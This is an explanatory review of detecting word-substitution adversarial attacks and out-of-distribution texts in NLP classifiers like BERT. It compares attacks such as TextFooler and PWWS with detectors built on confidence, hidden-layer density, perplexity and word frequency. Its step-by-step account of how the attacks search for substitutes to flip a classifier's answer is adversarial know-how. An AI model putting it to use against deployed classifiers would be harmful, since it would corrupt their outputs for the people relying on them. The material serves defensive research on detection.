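# Detecting out-of-distribution word-level perturbations in natural language processing models

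## Replaced words, shifted texts and the detector's task

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. In natural language processing, the inputs are texts and the model is often a classifier, which might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or a news story "sport" or "business". A classifier returns a label for any string of words, so a separate detector has to flag suspect texts. These include texts in which someone has replaced a few words and texts that come entirely from a different source from the training data.

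*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses the one-line review "This film offers many delights and surprises" as an example. A sentiment classifier trained on reviews has thousands of similar sentences in its training data. Replacing two common words with rare ones gives "This film proffers many delectations and surprises", which is still a favourable film review with five of its seven words unchanged. The classifier could instead be given a news item such as "Central bank holds rates as inflation cools", which contains only ordinary words but no opinion of a film.

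A text is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, write the training distribution as $P_0$ and define a shift as any case where new inputs follow a different distribution $\tilde{P}$, with $\tilde{P}(X) \neq P_0(X)$. Both altered versions of the review fit that definition, because Li and colleagues treat small edits as samples from a distribution that surrounds the original one. The definition concerns distributions, but a detector is given one text at a time. A real reviewer might well write "proffers", so flagging a text is always a guess about where it came from. Researchers also distinguish semantic shift, where the correct label is new, from non-semantic shift, where only the style and topic are new (Lang,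 Zheng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*).

A word-level perturbation replaces one or a few words in a text and leaves the rest unchanged. The news item is an example of sentence-level shift, where the whole text has a different source, topic or style from the training data. The literature also uses "sentence-level" for paraphrase attacks, which rewrite an entire sentence, keeping its meaning, to fool a classifier. Li and colleagues, for example, describe such rewriting as a sentence-level change. But a paraphrased film review is still a film review, so "sentence-level shift" below refers only to texts like the news item, not to paraphrases.

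### How a substitution attack works

Most research on replaced words concerns replacements that an attacker has searched for. The attacker starts from a text that the classifier gets right and looks for substitutes that make it answer wrongly; the result is an adversarial substitution, and the classifier is the victim. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, who published a large benchmark of attacked texts for testing detectors, state the condition for success as

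$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x_{\text{adv}}), \qquad C_i(x, x_{\text{adv}}) = 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

$F$ is the victim model and $F^*$ is an oracle that knows the correct label, in practice a human reader. Each $C_i$ is a yes-or-no check that the edited text $x_{\text{adv}}$ stays close enough to the original $x$. The formula does not evaluate $F^*$ on $x_{\text{adv}}$, so the checks alone must guarantee that the correct label is unchanged. Whether they do is the main dispute about these attacks.

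TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, shows the usual procedure. The attacker cannot look inside the victim but can submit texts and read off its probabilities. TextFooler first deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w_i).$$

If deleting the word flips the answer, the score also includes the rise in the wrong label's probability. TextFooler skips words like "the" and "when". Starting with the most influential word, it finds up to 50 neighbours in a space of word vectors that places synonyms close together. It keeps those whose cosine similarity to the original word exceeds 0.7 and whose part of speech matches. It then tries each candidate in the sentence, compares the new sentence with the old using a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole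 sentence into one vector, and discards candidates that change the meaning too much. If any remaining candidates flip the victim model's answer, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's probability most and goes on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues tried this on BERT, a pre-trained language model, using a version with 110 million parameters that they fine-tuned for classification. Changing 16.7% of the words in one-sentence film reviews reduced its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On the long reviews in the IMDb collection, changing only 6.1% of the words reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, but this took an average of 1,134 queries to the model per review.

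PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built lexical database. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first find, for every word, the synonym that lowers the correct label's probability most, and call that drop $\Delta P_i^*$. They also measure the word's saliency $S_i$, the drop when an "unknown" marker stands in its place. The attack replaces words in descending order of

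$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i^*,$$

so a word goes early if it matters to the victim and also has a damaging synonym. PWWS can swap names too, exchanging a place, for instance, for another place common in texts of other classes.

BAE masks a word and uses the language model BERT to predict substitutes that fit the sentence. These substitutes can change the sentence's meaning; Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that for "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good". They therefore filter the predictions by part of speech and sentence similarity. Some variants of BAE also insert words, so they fall outside the definition of a word-level perturbation.

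The fourth attack, TF-adj, is TextFooler's search with stricter checks. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to find thresholds at which people agree that the meaning is preserved, and added a grammar checker. The table gives the settings and success rates against BERT in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. IMDb consists of long film reviews, AG News of news items on four topics, and SST-2 of short sentences from film reviews.

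| Attack | Source of substitutes | What decides the order | Minimum similarity | Success on IMDb / AG News / SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbours among synonym vectors | Effect of deleting the word | Word 0.5, sentence 0.84 | 99% / 81% / 96% |
| PWWS | WordNet | Saliency times effect of the best synonym | None | 97% / 57% / 87% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for a masked word | Effect of deleting the word | Sentence 0.94 | 64% / 14% / 61% |
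| TF-adj | Neighbours among synonym vectors | Effect of deleting the word | Word 0.9, sentence 0.98 | 11% / 5% / 5% |

The same attack can have different settings in different papers. TextFooler's word-similarity threshold is 0.7 in the original work and 0.5 in the benchmark, while BAE's sentence-similarity threshold is 0.8 in the original and 0.94 in the benchmark. Yoo and colleagues generated all the benchmark's adversarial examples with the TextAttack library, whose version of PWWS does not swap named entities as the original does.

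Attacks succeed much less often when their word substitutions must meet stricter constraints. In experiments by Morris and colleagues on IMDb, the success rate fell from 85.0% with TextFooler to 13.9% with the stricter TF-adj. Removing only the word-similarity threshold raised it to 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to just 15.0%. Most of the attacks' success therefore comes from substitutes that are not very close synonyms.

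Human judgements of whether the looser attacks keep the meaning seem to depend on the question asked. Jin and colleagues asked judges whether original and edited sentences were similar, and film reviews averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 out of 5, where 4 stands for "agree". Their explanation, which seems right, is that two sentences differing in a few words look similar even when they say different things. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning.

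That weakens claims about how fragile BERT is. It also affects how to judge detectors. Garg and Ramakrishnan print TextFooler's version of the review quoted at the start: "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises." Catching a sentence this garbled proves little about a detector. TF-adj and BAE are harder tests, so a detector's results on them deserve more weight. The success rates all date from 2019 to 2022, and none concerns a large generative model. No comparable measurements from 2025 or 2026 turned up.

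### Rare words without a search

The edit from "offers" to "proffers" involved no search and most likely would not change a good classifier's answer. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that remove part of the search. Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random, but kept TextFooler's method of choosing substitutes and the share of words changed. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack and 86.0% with no attack. It still classified correctly roughly four in five of the reviews it had got right before the random replacements. On AG News, the corresponding accuracies were 80.8%, 12.5% and 94.2%.

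Random replacement can also do harm if enough words are changed. Ren and colleagues swapped in random WordNet synonyms until the answer changed, and a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDb fell from 86.55% to 45.36%. This required replacing 22% of the words, whereas PWWS reduced the same network's accuracy to 5.5% by replacing under 4%. Neither experiment chose substitutes for their rarity, so the effect of rare words alone remains an inference. The experiments do show that a text can change without changing the classifier's answer. A detector tuned to unusual vocabulary may flag "proffers" and "delectations" even though the classifier still labels the review correctly.

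### Three standard scores

A detector gives each text a detection score, and here a higher score means a more abnormal text. Three scores are common in the field, and none requires training on edited or out-of-distribution texts.

The simplest uses the victim's own confidence. If $p(y=k \mid x)$ is the probability the victim assigns to class $k$, the maximum class probability gives the score

$$s_{\text{conf}}(x) = 1 - \max_k \, p(y=k \mid x).$$

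Lang and colleagues credit the idea to Hendrycks and Gimpel in 2017. It relies on the expectation that a classifier will be less confident on unfamiliar input. Of two examples from Ren and colleagues, the first fits this expectation and the second does not. When "laughable" replaced "funny" in a film review, the victim model's prediction changed from "positive" with 96.72% confidence to "negative" with 74.78%, and the score rose from 0.03 to 0.25. When "atomic" replaced "nuclear" in a headline about Seoul's allies, the prediction changed from "science and technology" with 74.25% confidence to "world" with 86.66%. The score fell from 0.26 to 0.13, so the attacked headline looked more normal than the clean one.

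A score can also come from further inside the classifier. Just before its final layer, a network such as BERT has condensed the text into a vector $z$, its hidden representation, with 768 numbers in the usual version. Training pulls texts of the same class into clusters. The detector's builder computes the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ of each class from the training texts and treats the cluster as a multivariate Gaussian:

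$$p(z \mid y=k) \propto \exp\left\{-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\right\}.$$

This probability is the feature density of the text. The square root of $(z-\mu_k)^{T}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in units of the cluster's spread. Suppose a cluster has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A text two units from the centre is at distance 1 along the wide direction, which is unremarkable, but at distance 4 along the narrow one, and almost no training text lies that far out. Yoo and colleagues evaluate the density under the class that the victim model predicts and treat texts with low density as suspect. If the classes have different covariances, density and distance can rank texts differently, because the Gaussian density at a given distance is lower for clusters that are spread over a larger volume.

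The remaining score ignores the victim and looks only at the wording. A language model estimates the probability $q$ of each word given the words before it. For a text of $n$ words the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

which is high when the text surprises the model. It carries the same information as the average log-likelihood per word, with the sign reversed. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Yoo and colleagues compute it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

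Because of the division by $n$, a single replaced word raises perplexity less in a longer text. Suppose an edit to a text of perplexity 20 makes one word a thousand times less probable and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. In a text of 16 words, the median length in SST-2, perplexity rises to about 31. In one of 161 words, the IMDb median, it rises only to about 21, which is well within the ordinary variation between reviews. A foreign text, by contrast, can have improbable words throughout. It can also be fluent, like the line about the central bank, which would have low perplexity under GPT-2 because a general language model has no information about which texts the classifier was trained on.

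### From scores to decisions

The user of a detector sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. For example, a detector might give ten clean reviews the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 14, and five perturbed reviews the scores 4.5, 6.5, 10, 12 and 18. With the threshold at 9.5, the detector wrongly flags one of the ten clean reviews, a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%, and catches three of the five perturbed reviews, a true positive rate (TPR) of 60%. Its "TPR at 10% FPR" is therefore 60%.

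Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are perturbed, here three out of four. F1 combines precision with the TPR as their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67.$$

AUROC, often shortened to AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen perturbed text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The example has 5 × 10 = 50 such pairs, and the perturbed review scores higher in 38 of them, so the AUROC is 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

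Changing the proportion of clean texts can change F1 without changing AUROC or TPR. With a hundred clean reviews and the same spread of scores, there would be ten false alarms and three correct detections, and F1 would drop to 0.33. A detector with a high AUROC can also have a poor TPR at the threshold someone intends to use.

Yoo and colleagues mistakenly define TPR in words as the fraction of true adversarial samples among those *predicted* adversarial, which is precision, but their results show that they computed the ordinary TPR. For their own detector against TextFooler on IMDb with BERT, they report a TPR of 96.6% and an F1 of 93.5% at 10% FPR. With equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, an ordinary TPR of 96.6% gives that F1.

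### Noticing an edit, noticing harm, and repair

A defender might want to do three things that are easily confused. The first is to detect that somebody changed the text, and the second is to detect that the change caused the classifier to make an error. The third is repair, which means recovering the answer that the original text would have received.

Substituting "proffers" and "delectations" is an edit, but it does no harm if the classifier still predicts "positive". Replacing "good" with "bad" in the sentence about the food changes the classifier's prediction, and the new prediction is correct. Repairing that edit would mean guessing the original word, which no reader could know from the edited sentence. When all the attacked texts in a test come from successful attacks, as in the main experiments of Yoo and colleagues, every attacked text has both an edit and a changed prediction, so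 a good score doesn't show which of the two the detector is picking up.

Which job matters depends on the use. Yoo and colleagues consider a company that classifies thousands of reviews to learn what its customers think. An attacked review isn't evidence of a customer's opinion, so counting it would distort the results even if it were labeled correctly. They therefore recommend discarding such reviews instead of correcting them, and for this company even a failed attack is worth catching. A service that must answer every user cannot discard texts so freely. It can correct flagged texts in a separate step, but this delays answers to users whose ordinary texts were flagged by mistake.

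## How a replaced word and a shifted text differ inside a classifier

A film review with a few replaced words keeps most of its original wording, whereas a news item can differ from a film review in almost every word. The difference matters for any score that averages over words, as perplexity does. If $k$ of a text's $n$ words change, the average moves by

$$\Delta = \frac{k}{n}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the average change per replaced word.

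Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A text's average surprisal is the logarithm of its perplexity. As an illustration, if an ordinary word has a surprisal of 3 nats and an odd replacement has 10, then $\delta = 7$. Five replacements in a 161-word film review raise the average by 5 × 7 / 161 ≈ 0.22 nats, and two in a 16-word sentence raise it by 2 × 7 / 16 ≈ 0.88 nats. If a text from another source contains no odd words but each of its words is 1 nat more surprising than usual, its average rises by 1 nat, whatever its length.

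A detector has to distinguish this rise from the ordinary variation between clean texts. If single-word surprisals are independent with a standard deviation of 3 nats (again an illustrative value), their average over $n$ words has a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ nats.

| Text | Change | Rise in average (nats) | Standard deviation among clean texts | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
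| 161 words | Five words, 7 nats each | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.9 |
| 161 words | Every word, 1 nat each | 1.00 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| 16 words | Two words, 7 nats each | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 16 words | Every word, 1 nat each | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.3 |

Replaced words and a shifted text are about equally hard to detect in a short sentence, but in a long review the shift is obvious and the replacements are hidden by the ordinary variation between words. For replacements, the last column is $k\delta/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single word, and it falls as the text gets longer. For a shift of $d$ nats per word, it is $d\sqrt{n}/\sigma$, which rises with length.

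This model is crude. Reviewers differ in style, so long clean reviews vary more than the table assumes. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so an odd word also changes the surprisal of the words that follow, and $\delta$ has to include that effect. Attackers also replace more words in longer texts. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDb reviews, which would be about ten out of 161.

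Actual perplexity results only partly fit the model. Yoo and colleagues found that GPT-2 perplexity detected TextFooler's attacks on BERT with an AUROC of 0.77 on IMDb, 0.91 on AG News and 0.73 on SST-2. The median text lengths in these datasets are 161, 44 and 16 words, respectively. The short SST-2 sentences were the hardest case, although dilution alone would make them the easiest, probably because perplexity varies so much among short clean sentences. The AG News figure may be high because news writing is fairly uniform in style, but that is a guess.

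### Clean, attacked and shifted texts side by side

Perplexity comes from a separate language model, but Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, looked for differences between attacked and shifted texts inside the victim classifier itself. They used BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, fine-tuned on IMDb, SST-2 or AG News. For each classifier, the shifted texts came from the other two datasets and from Yelp Polarity, a collection of restaurant reviews. The attacked texts came from all four attacks in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, so each in-distribution dataset has twelve pairings of a shifted source with an attack.

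Chiang and Lee treat any other dataset as out-of-distribution but acknowledge that the degree varies. SST-2 and IMDb both consist of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and differ mainly in length. Lang and colleagues would call a move from one to the other a non-semantic shift, and a move from either to AG News a semantic shift, because a news item has no correct label in a sentiment task.

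Each test used 500 clean, 500 attacked and 500 shifted texts where enough existed. TF-adj succeeds so rarely that it supplied only 40 attacked texts for the SST-2 version of BERT and 172 for the AG News version, so results for those two deserve little weight. Chiang and Lee split the successful attacks into halves so that a clean text and its attacked version would not appear in the same test. They took attacked texts from one half and clean originals from the other, adding originals from failed attacks if there were too few. They also deleted leftover formatting codes, such as HTML line-break tags, which would have revealed a text's source.

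Attacks start only from texts that the classifier labels correctly, so the clean set contains none of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so a detector that relies on confidence probably performs better here than it would on everyday input.

### Vocabulary alone is unreliable

Chiang and Lee first compared the texts without using the classifier. They turned each text into a bag-of-words vector $b(x)$, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary and ignores word order. An entry is the token's count in the text multiplied by a weight that is larger for tokens found in few training texts. The score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the average vector $\bar{b}$ of the training texts:

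$$s_{\text{BOW}}(x) = \frac{b(x) \cdot \bar{b}}{\lVert b(x) \rVert \, \lVert \bar{b} \rVert}.$$

In most pairings, the shifted texts had much lower similarity than the clean texts, while the attacked texts had similarity close to that of the clean texts. Chiang and Lee attribute the result for attacked texts to the fact that the attacks replaced less than a quarter of the words. The tokenizer may also contribute, because it splits a rare word such as "delectations" into pieces that occur in many other words.

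The shifted texts did not always have low similarity. With AG News as the training data, IMDb reviews were closer to the average training vector than AG News's own test items were. Length may be responsible, since long reviews contain more of the everyday words that dominate an average than short news items do. With SST-2 as the training data, AG News as the shifted source and BAE as the attack, the scores of all three groups overlapped almost completely. A threshold on this score could not have worked in both cases, and Chiang and Lee rejected it. Their test combines a text's whole vocabulary into one similarity score, which dilutes odd words just as averaging does. Detectors that look up the frequency of each word separately avoid this weakness.

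### Early layers and late layers

BERT processes a text in twelve layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for the whole text. BERT puts an extra token at the start of the text, and the classifier bases its answer on that token's final vector. Chiang and Lee represented a text at each layer either by the extra token's vector or by the average of all the tokens' vectors. The pattern was the same either way, but clearer with the extra token.

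At each layer $l$ they fitted a Gaussian to every class, using 4,000 training texts per class. If $h^l$ is the text's vector, $\hat{\mu}^l_c$ the mean of class $c$ and $\hat{\Sigma}^l$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is, leaving out a constant,

$$S^l(x) = \max_c \; -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log|\hat{\Sigma}^l| + (h^l-\hat{\mu}^l_c)^{T}(\hat{\Sigma}^l)^{-1}(h^l-\hat{\mu}^l_c)\right].$$

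This is the logarithm of the feature density under the best-fitting class. A high value indicates a typical text, so the detection score is the negative of this value. Because the classes share a covariance, the first term is the same for every text at a given layer, so the score ranks texts only by their Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean.

For the BERT model trained on IMDb, SST-2 texts already scored clearly lower than clean reviews at layer 1, while reviews attacked with TextFooler scored almost the same as clean ones. By layer 10 the attacked reviews had begun to differ from the clean ones, but the two groups still overlapped heavily, and they separated better only in the last two layers. The SST-2 texts, in contrast, looked more like IMDb reviews at layer 12 than at layer 1.

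Chiang and Lee report that this pattern held for all their datasets and attacks and both models. Layer 2 was the best for telling shifted texts from clean ones, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the worst case. The last layer was usually the best for detecting attacked texts, with an AUROC of at least 0.8 for TextFooler and PWWS and at least 0.7 for BAE. In one sentence of their appendix, they write that shifted texts are harder to recognise in early layers, but this contradicts their layer-2 results and is probably a mistake.

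They do not test why the pattern arises, but the structure of the model suggests an explanation. In the first layer, the extra token's vector is built largely from a weighted average of information about the other tokens. Replacing a few words with synonyms barely changes this average, while every word of a text from elsewhere can change it. The output of later layers is much less like a plain average, and fine-tuning has organised those layers around the class labels. The attacker has searched for substitutes that strongly affect the label, so a displacement that was tiny at layer 1 becomes large by layer 12.

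The same reasoning explains the results for shifted texts. With IMDb as the training data, SST-2 and Yelp texts became more like clean texts in the deeper layers, but AG News texts did not. A layer organised by sentiment can place film and restaurant reviews by the sentiment they express, whereas a news report about interest rates usually expresses none. Early layers can also pick up differences in length and format, which may partly explain why they distinguish SST-2 from IMDb so well. Telling these two datasets apart therefore doesn't show that the detector has recognised a new topic.

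Later work supports the general point about layers but not the choice of layer 2. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) covers only shifted texts, but with four models, more than 186 pairs of datasets in four languages, and tasks with up to 150 classes. The last layer was rarely the best, and the best layer varied with the datasets. The paper's method therefore calculates a score, such as the Mahalanobis distance, at every layer and compares these scores with those of training texts from each class. The text's final score comes from the class it matches best. This did about as well as choosing the best layer with hindsight, which isn't possible in practice because users don't know in advance what kind of shifted text they will get.

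The 2025 studies found on this question concern images. In *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), some intermediate layers of an image classifier consistently detected out-of-distribution inputs better than its output did, and the layer with the strongest signal depended on the type of shift. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) also reports complementary signals across layers, especially in CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. The search found no 2025 or 2026 study that repeats the layer-by-layer comparison of attacked and shifted texts or extends it to a large generative model.

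### Confidence at the output

The classifier's maximum class probability gave nearly the opposite result from the early layers. Chiang and Lee found values close to 1 on clean texts, while on attacked texts the values were spread between 1 and the lowest possible figure, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.25 for four. Shifted texts followed no single pattern. The BERT trained on IMDb gave much lower maximum probabilities for AG News items than for film reviews, but the one trained on AG News often gave very high ones for the film reviews in SST-2.

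Classifiers probably have low confidence on attacked texts because of when the attacks stop. TextFooler ends its search as soon as the classifier's answer changes, when the wrong label may be only slightly ahead. The low confidence then comes from stopping at that point rather than from the odd word. If a classifier still answers "positive" after "offers" is replaced with "proffers", it would be about as confident as before, so a detector that uses maximum probability would miss the edit. An attacker can also keep searching after the answer changes, as Yoo and colleagues tried.

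Nothing similar pushes a shifted text towards the boundary between classes. The text can be far from all the training data and still lie well to one side of that boundary. The classifier's probabilities have to add up to 1 even when no label applies, so an AG News classifier has to put a film review under world news, sport, business or science and technology, and it may do so with high confidence.

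### A two-stage separator

Shifted texts look unusual in the classifier's early layers and have unpredictable outputs, while attacked texts look normal in those layers but get low-confidence predictions. Chiang and Lee used both observations to build a detector that sorts texts into three groups. It first computes the layer-2 density $S^2(x)$ and labels the text shifted if this is below a threshold. Otherwise, it labels the text attacked if the maximum probability is too low, and clean if not.

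A detector should distinguish shifted texts from attacked ones because they call for different responses. A film-review classifier shouldn't label a news item at all, but an attacked review still has a correct label, which a repair step can try to recover.

Stage one has to tell shifted texts from clean and attacked texts together. These are its AUROCs with BERT, averaged over the four attacks:

| Classifier | Shifted texts from Yelp Polarity | From AG News | From SST-2 | From IMDb |
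|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on IMDb | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Trained on SST-2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | – | 0.99 |
| Trained on AG News | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 0.93 |

With RoBERTa, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 1.00. The weakest results with BERT all come from the AG News classifier. Chiang and Lee call the separation almost perfect for every combination, which overstates an AUROC of 0.86. At that score, a shifted text looked more normal than a clean or attacked one in about one pair out of seven.

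For stage two, Chiang and Lee removed all the shifted texts from the test, assuming that stage one had caught them. The AUROCs in the next table, from 0.75 to 0.98, therefore measure only how well maximum probability separates attacked texts from clean ones. In their appendix, they run both stages in sequence on clean, attacked and shifted texts. They set each threshold at the 5th percentile of scores from a separate set of clean texts, so setting the thresholds requires no attacked or shifted examples. The table gives the share of texts that the full separator put in the right group for BERT, as a range over the three shifted sources.

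| Attack | IMDb: stage two | IMDb: full accuracy | SST-2: stage two | SST-2: full accuracy | AG News: stage two | AG News: full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.98 | 0.83–0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.97 | 0.75–0.82 |
| PWWS | 0.98 | 0.81–0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.94 | 0.66–0.74 |
| BAE | 0.97 | 0.78–0.89 | 0.75 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.89 | 0.53–0.63 |
| TF-adj | 0.82 | 0.63–0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.88 | 0.55–0.70 |

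Guessing among three equal groups would give an accuracy of 0.33, so the separator does better than chance, and it works well on long film reviews with TextFooler or PWWS. But its accuracies are much less impressive than the separate AUROCs would lead one to expect, and the lowest ones overstate how well it sorts abnormal texts. Each threshold rejects about 5% of clean texts, so the separator should label roughly 90% to 95% of them correctly. For BAE on AG News with Yelp as the shifted source, the overall accuracy was 0.533 over three groups of 500. If about 460 of the clean texts were labelled correctly, only about 340 of the 1,000 abnormal texts were. The separator would then have put about two-thirds of the abnormal texts in the wrong group, even though the two stages had AUROCs near 0.87 and 0.89.

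Some of those errors would come from the assumption behind the stage-two scores. Stage two mislabels any Yelp review that passes stage one, as attacked if the classifier is unsure about it and as clean if the classifier is confident.

The high accuracies for TF-adj on SST-2 are misleading in the other direction. With only 40 attacked texts and the usual 500 in each of the other groups, a separator could miss every attacked text and still be right 96% of the time. The accuracies of 0.85 to 0.92 in the table are therefore almost no evidence of how well a separator picks out TF-adj texts.

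Chiang and Lee also claim that maximum probability is simpler than the density detector of Yoo and colleagues and equally powerful. The results support this for TextFooler, where Yoo and colleagues report 0.98 on IMDb, 0.88 on SST-2 and 0.97 on AG News with BERT. On BAE, the density detector scores higher on SST-2 (0.81 against 0.75) and AG News (0.97 against 0.89), but not on IMDb. On TF-adj, it scores 0.99 on IMDb, against 0.82 for maximum probability. Maximum probability therefore falls behind mainly on the stricter attacks, which matter more.

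The comparison is only approximate because the two teams chose their clean texts differently, and the 0.82 may partly reflect that choice. TF-adj succeeds on about one IMDb review in nine, and Chiang and Lee took their clean texts from the original versions of those reviews. Reviews that are misclassified after such small changes were probably close to the decision boundary, so the classifier's confidence on them would have been lower even before the attack.

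### Removing words and removing sentences

An earlier study, *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020), seems to point the opposite way. It concerns tools that explain a classifier's answer by deleting words from a text and observing how the output changes. Rychener and colleagues suspected that random word deletions produce texts so unlike normal writing that the classifier's answers to them are meaningless, and that deleting whole sentences would do less damage.

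In their first experiment they took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, removed one random sentence from each, and separately removed the same number of words at random. They then compared BERT's last-layer vectors for the altered passages with those for the originals. Their measure was the Wasserstein distance,

$$W_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\lVert x-y \rVert,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching the vectors in one collection $P$ with those in another collection $Q$. It is the average distance the vectors would have to move, under the most economical matching, to turn one collection into the other. Removing words gave a distance of 8.6 and removing a sentence gave 4.1.

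Removing a whole sentence's worth of words at random badly damages a passage, so Rychener and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they removed only five words. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell altered texts from originals using last-layer vectors from four pretrained language models. Guessing would be right half the time. The passages came from Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, the New York Times and Reddit.

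| Language model | Accuracy, five words removed | Accuracy, one sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79–0.81 | 0.57–0.59 |
| DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT | 0.78–0.79 | 0.56–0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86–0.87 | 0.70–0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.91–0.92 | 0.60–0.61 |

The ranges cover the four sources of text. The Wikipedia passages average 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, so deleting five words removes under 4% of a typical passage and deleting a sentence removes about 20%, yet the smaller deletion was much easier to detect. ELECTRA's high accuracy may come from its pretraining, in which it learns to tell whether each token is original or a replacement. RoBERTa is an exception to the general finding, because even a missing sentence left a fairly clear trace in it. Rychener and colleagues do not explain why.

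This result does not contradict Chiang and Lee's, even though changes to words were hard to detect in one study and easy in the other, because the two studies altered the words in different ways. Removing five words at random can take away a sentence's verb or subject and leave text that no one would write. An attacker's substitute usually has the same part of speech as the original word, so a good substitution leaves the grammar intact. Deletion also falls outside the definition of a word-level perturbation, so the 0.81 for BERT is not an estimate of how well a detector would find replaced words.

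The "sentence" side of the comparison differs even more. Removing one sentence from a Wikipedia passage leaves its topic, style and remaining sentences intact, so it is not a sentence-level shift. Chiang and Lee's shifted texts came from a different dataset, and Rychener and colleagues' results don't suggest that those texts would be hard to recognise.

The methods differ as well. Rychener and colleagues used models that had not been fine-tuned for a classification task, and took only the last layer, the same layer in which Chiang and Lee found that attacked texts stand out. Their random forest had a large advantage because it was trained on examples of the alterations it had to detect, while Chiang and Lee's Gaussians were fitted only to clean training texts.

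The deletion results limit the averaging argument. Deleting five words from a passage of 138 would barely move an average over separate words, but it changes BERT's final vector enough for a trained detector to detect the deletion four times out of five. The final vector also depends on how the words fit together, which deletion disrupts. It is unclear whether a well-chosen synonym disrupts this as much, and we found no study that compares replacement, deletion and a change of source on the same model and layers.

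## Word frequency as the signal

Averaging over a whole text hides a few odd words, but a detector can check the frequency of each word separately. "Proffers" and "delectations" are probably much rarer in film reviews than "offers" and "delights", and anyone with the classifier's training texts can count them. These counts help only if attacks regularly introduce rare words and the detector can distinguish them from the rare words that writers choose themselves.

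### How much rarer the substitutes are

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) compared how often replaced words and their substitutes occur in the classifier's training set. They tested four attacks on RoBERTa, using 2,000 IMDb reviews and the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2. One attack was PWWS. Another, Genetic, produces many edited versions of a text, keeps the most damaging and edits those further. The other two are simple baselines that replace randomly chosen words. The Random baseline uses any WordNet synonym, while Prioritized uses the synonym that most changes the correct label's probability.

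The frequencies are natural logarithms of counts, so a difference of $\Delta$ between two averages means one group is typically $e^{\Delta}$ times rarer. For PWWS on IMDb, the replaced words averaged 6.9 and the substitutes 4.4, so the substitutes were about $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ times rarer.

The size of this gap relative to the ordinary spread of word frequencies is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The standard deviations were 2.3 for the replaced words and 2.5 for the substitutes, which gives

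$$d = \frac{6.9 - 4.4}{\sqrt{(2.3^2 + 2.5^2)/2}} \approx 1.0.$$

By convention, 0.5 is a moderate effect and 0.8 a large one.

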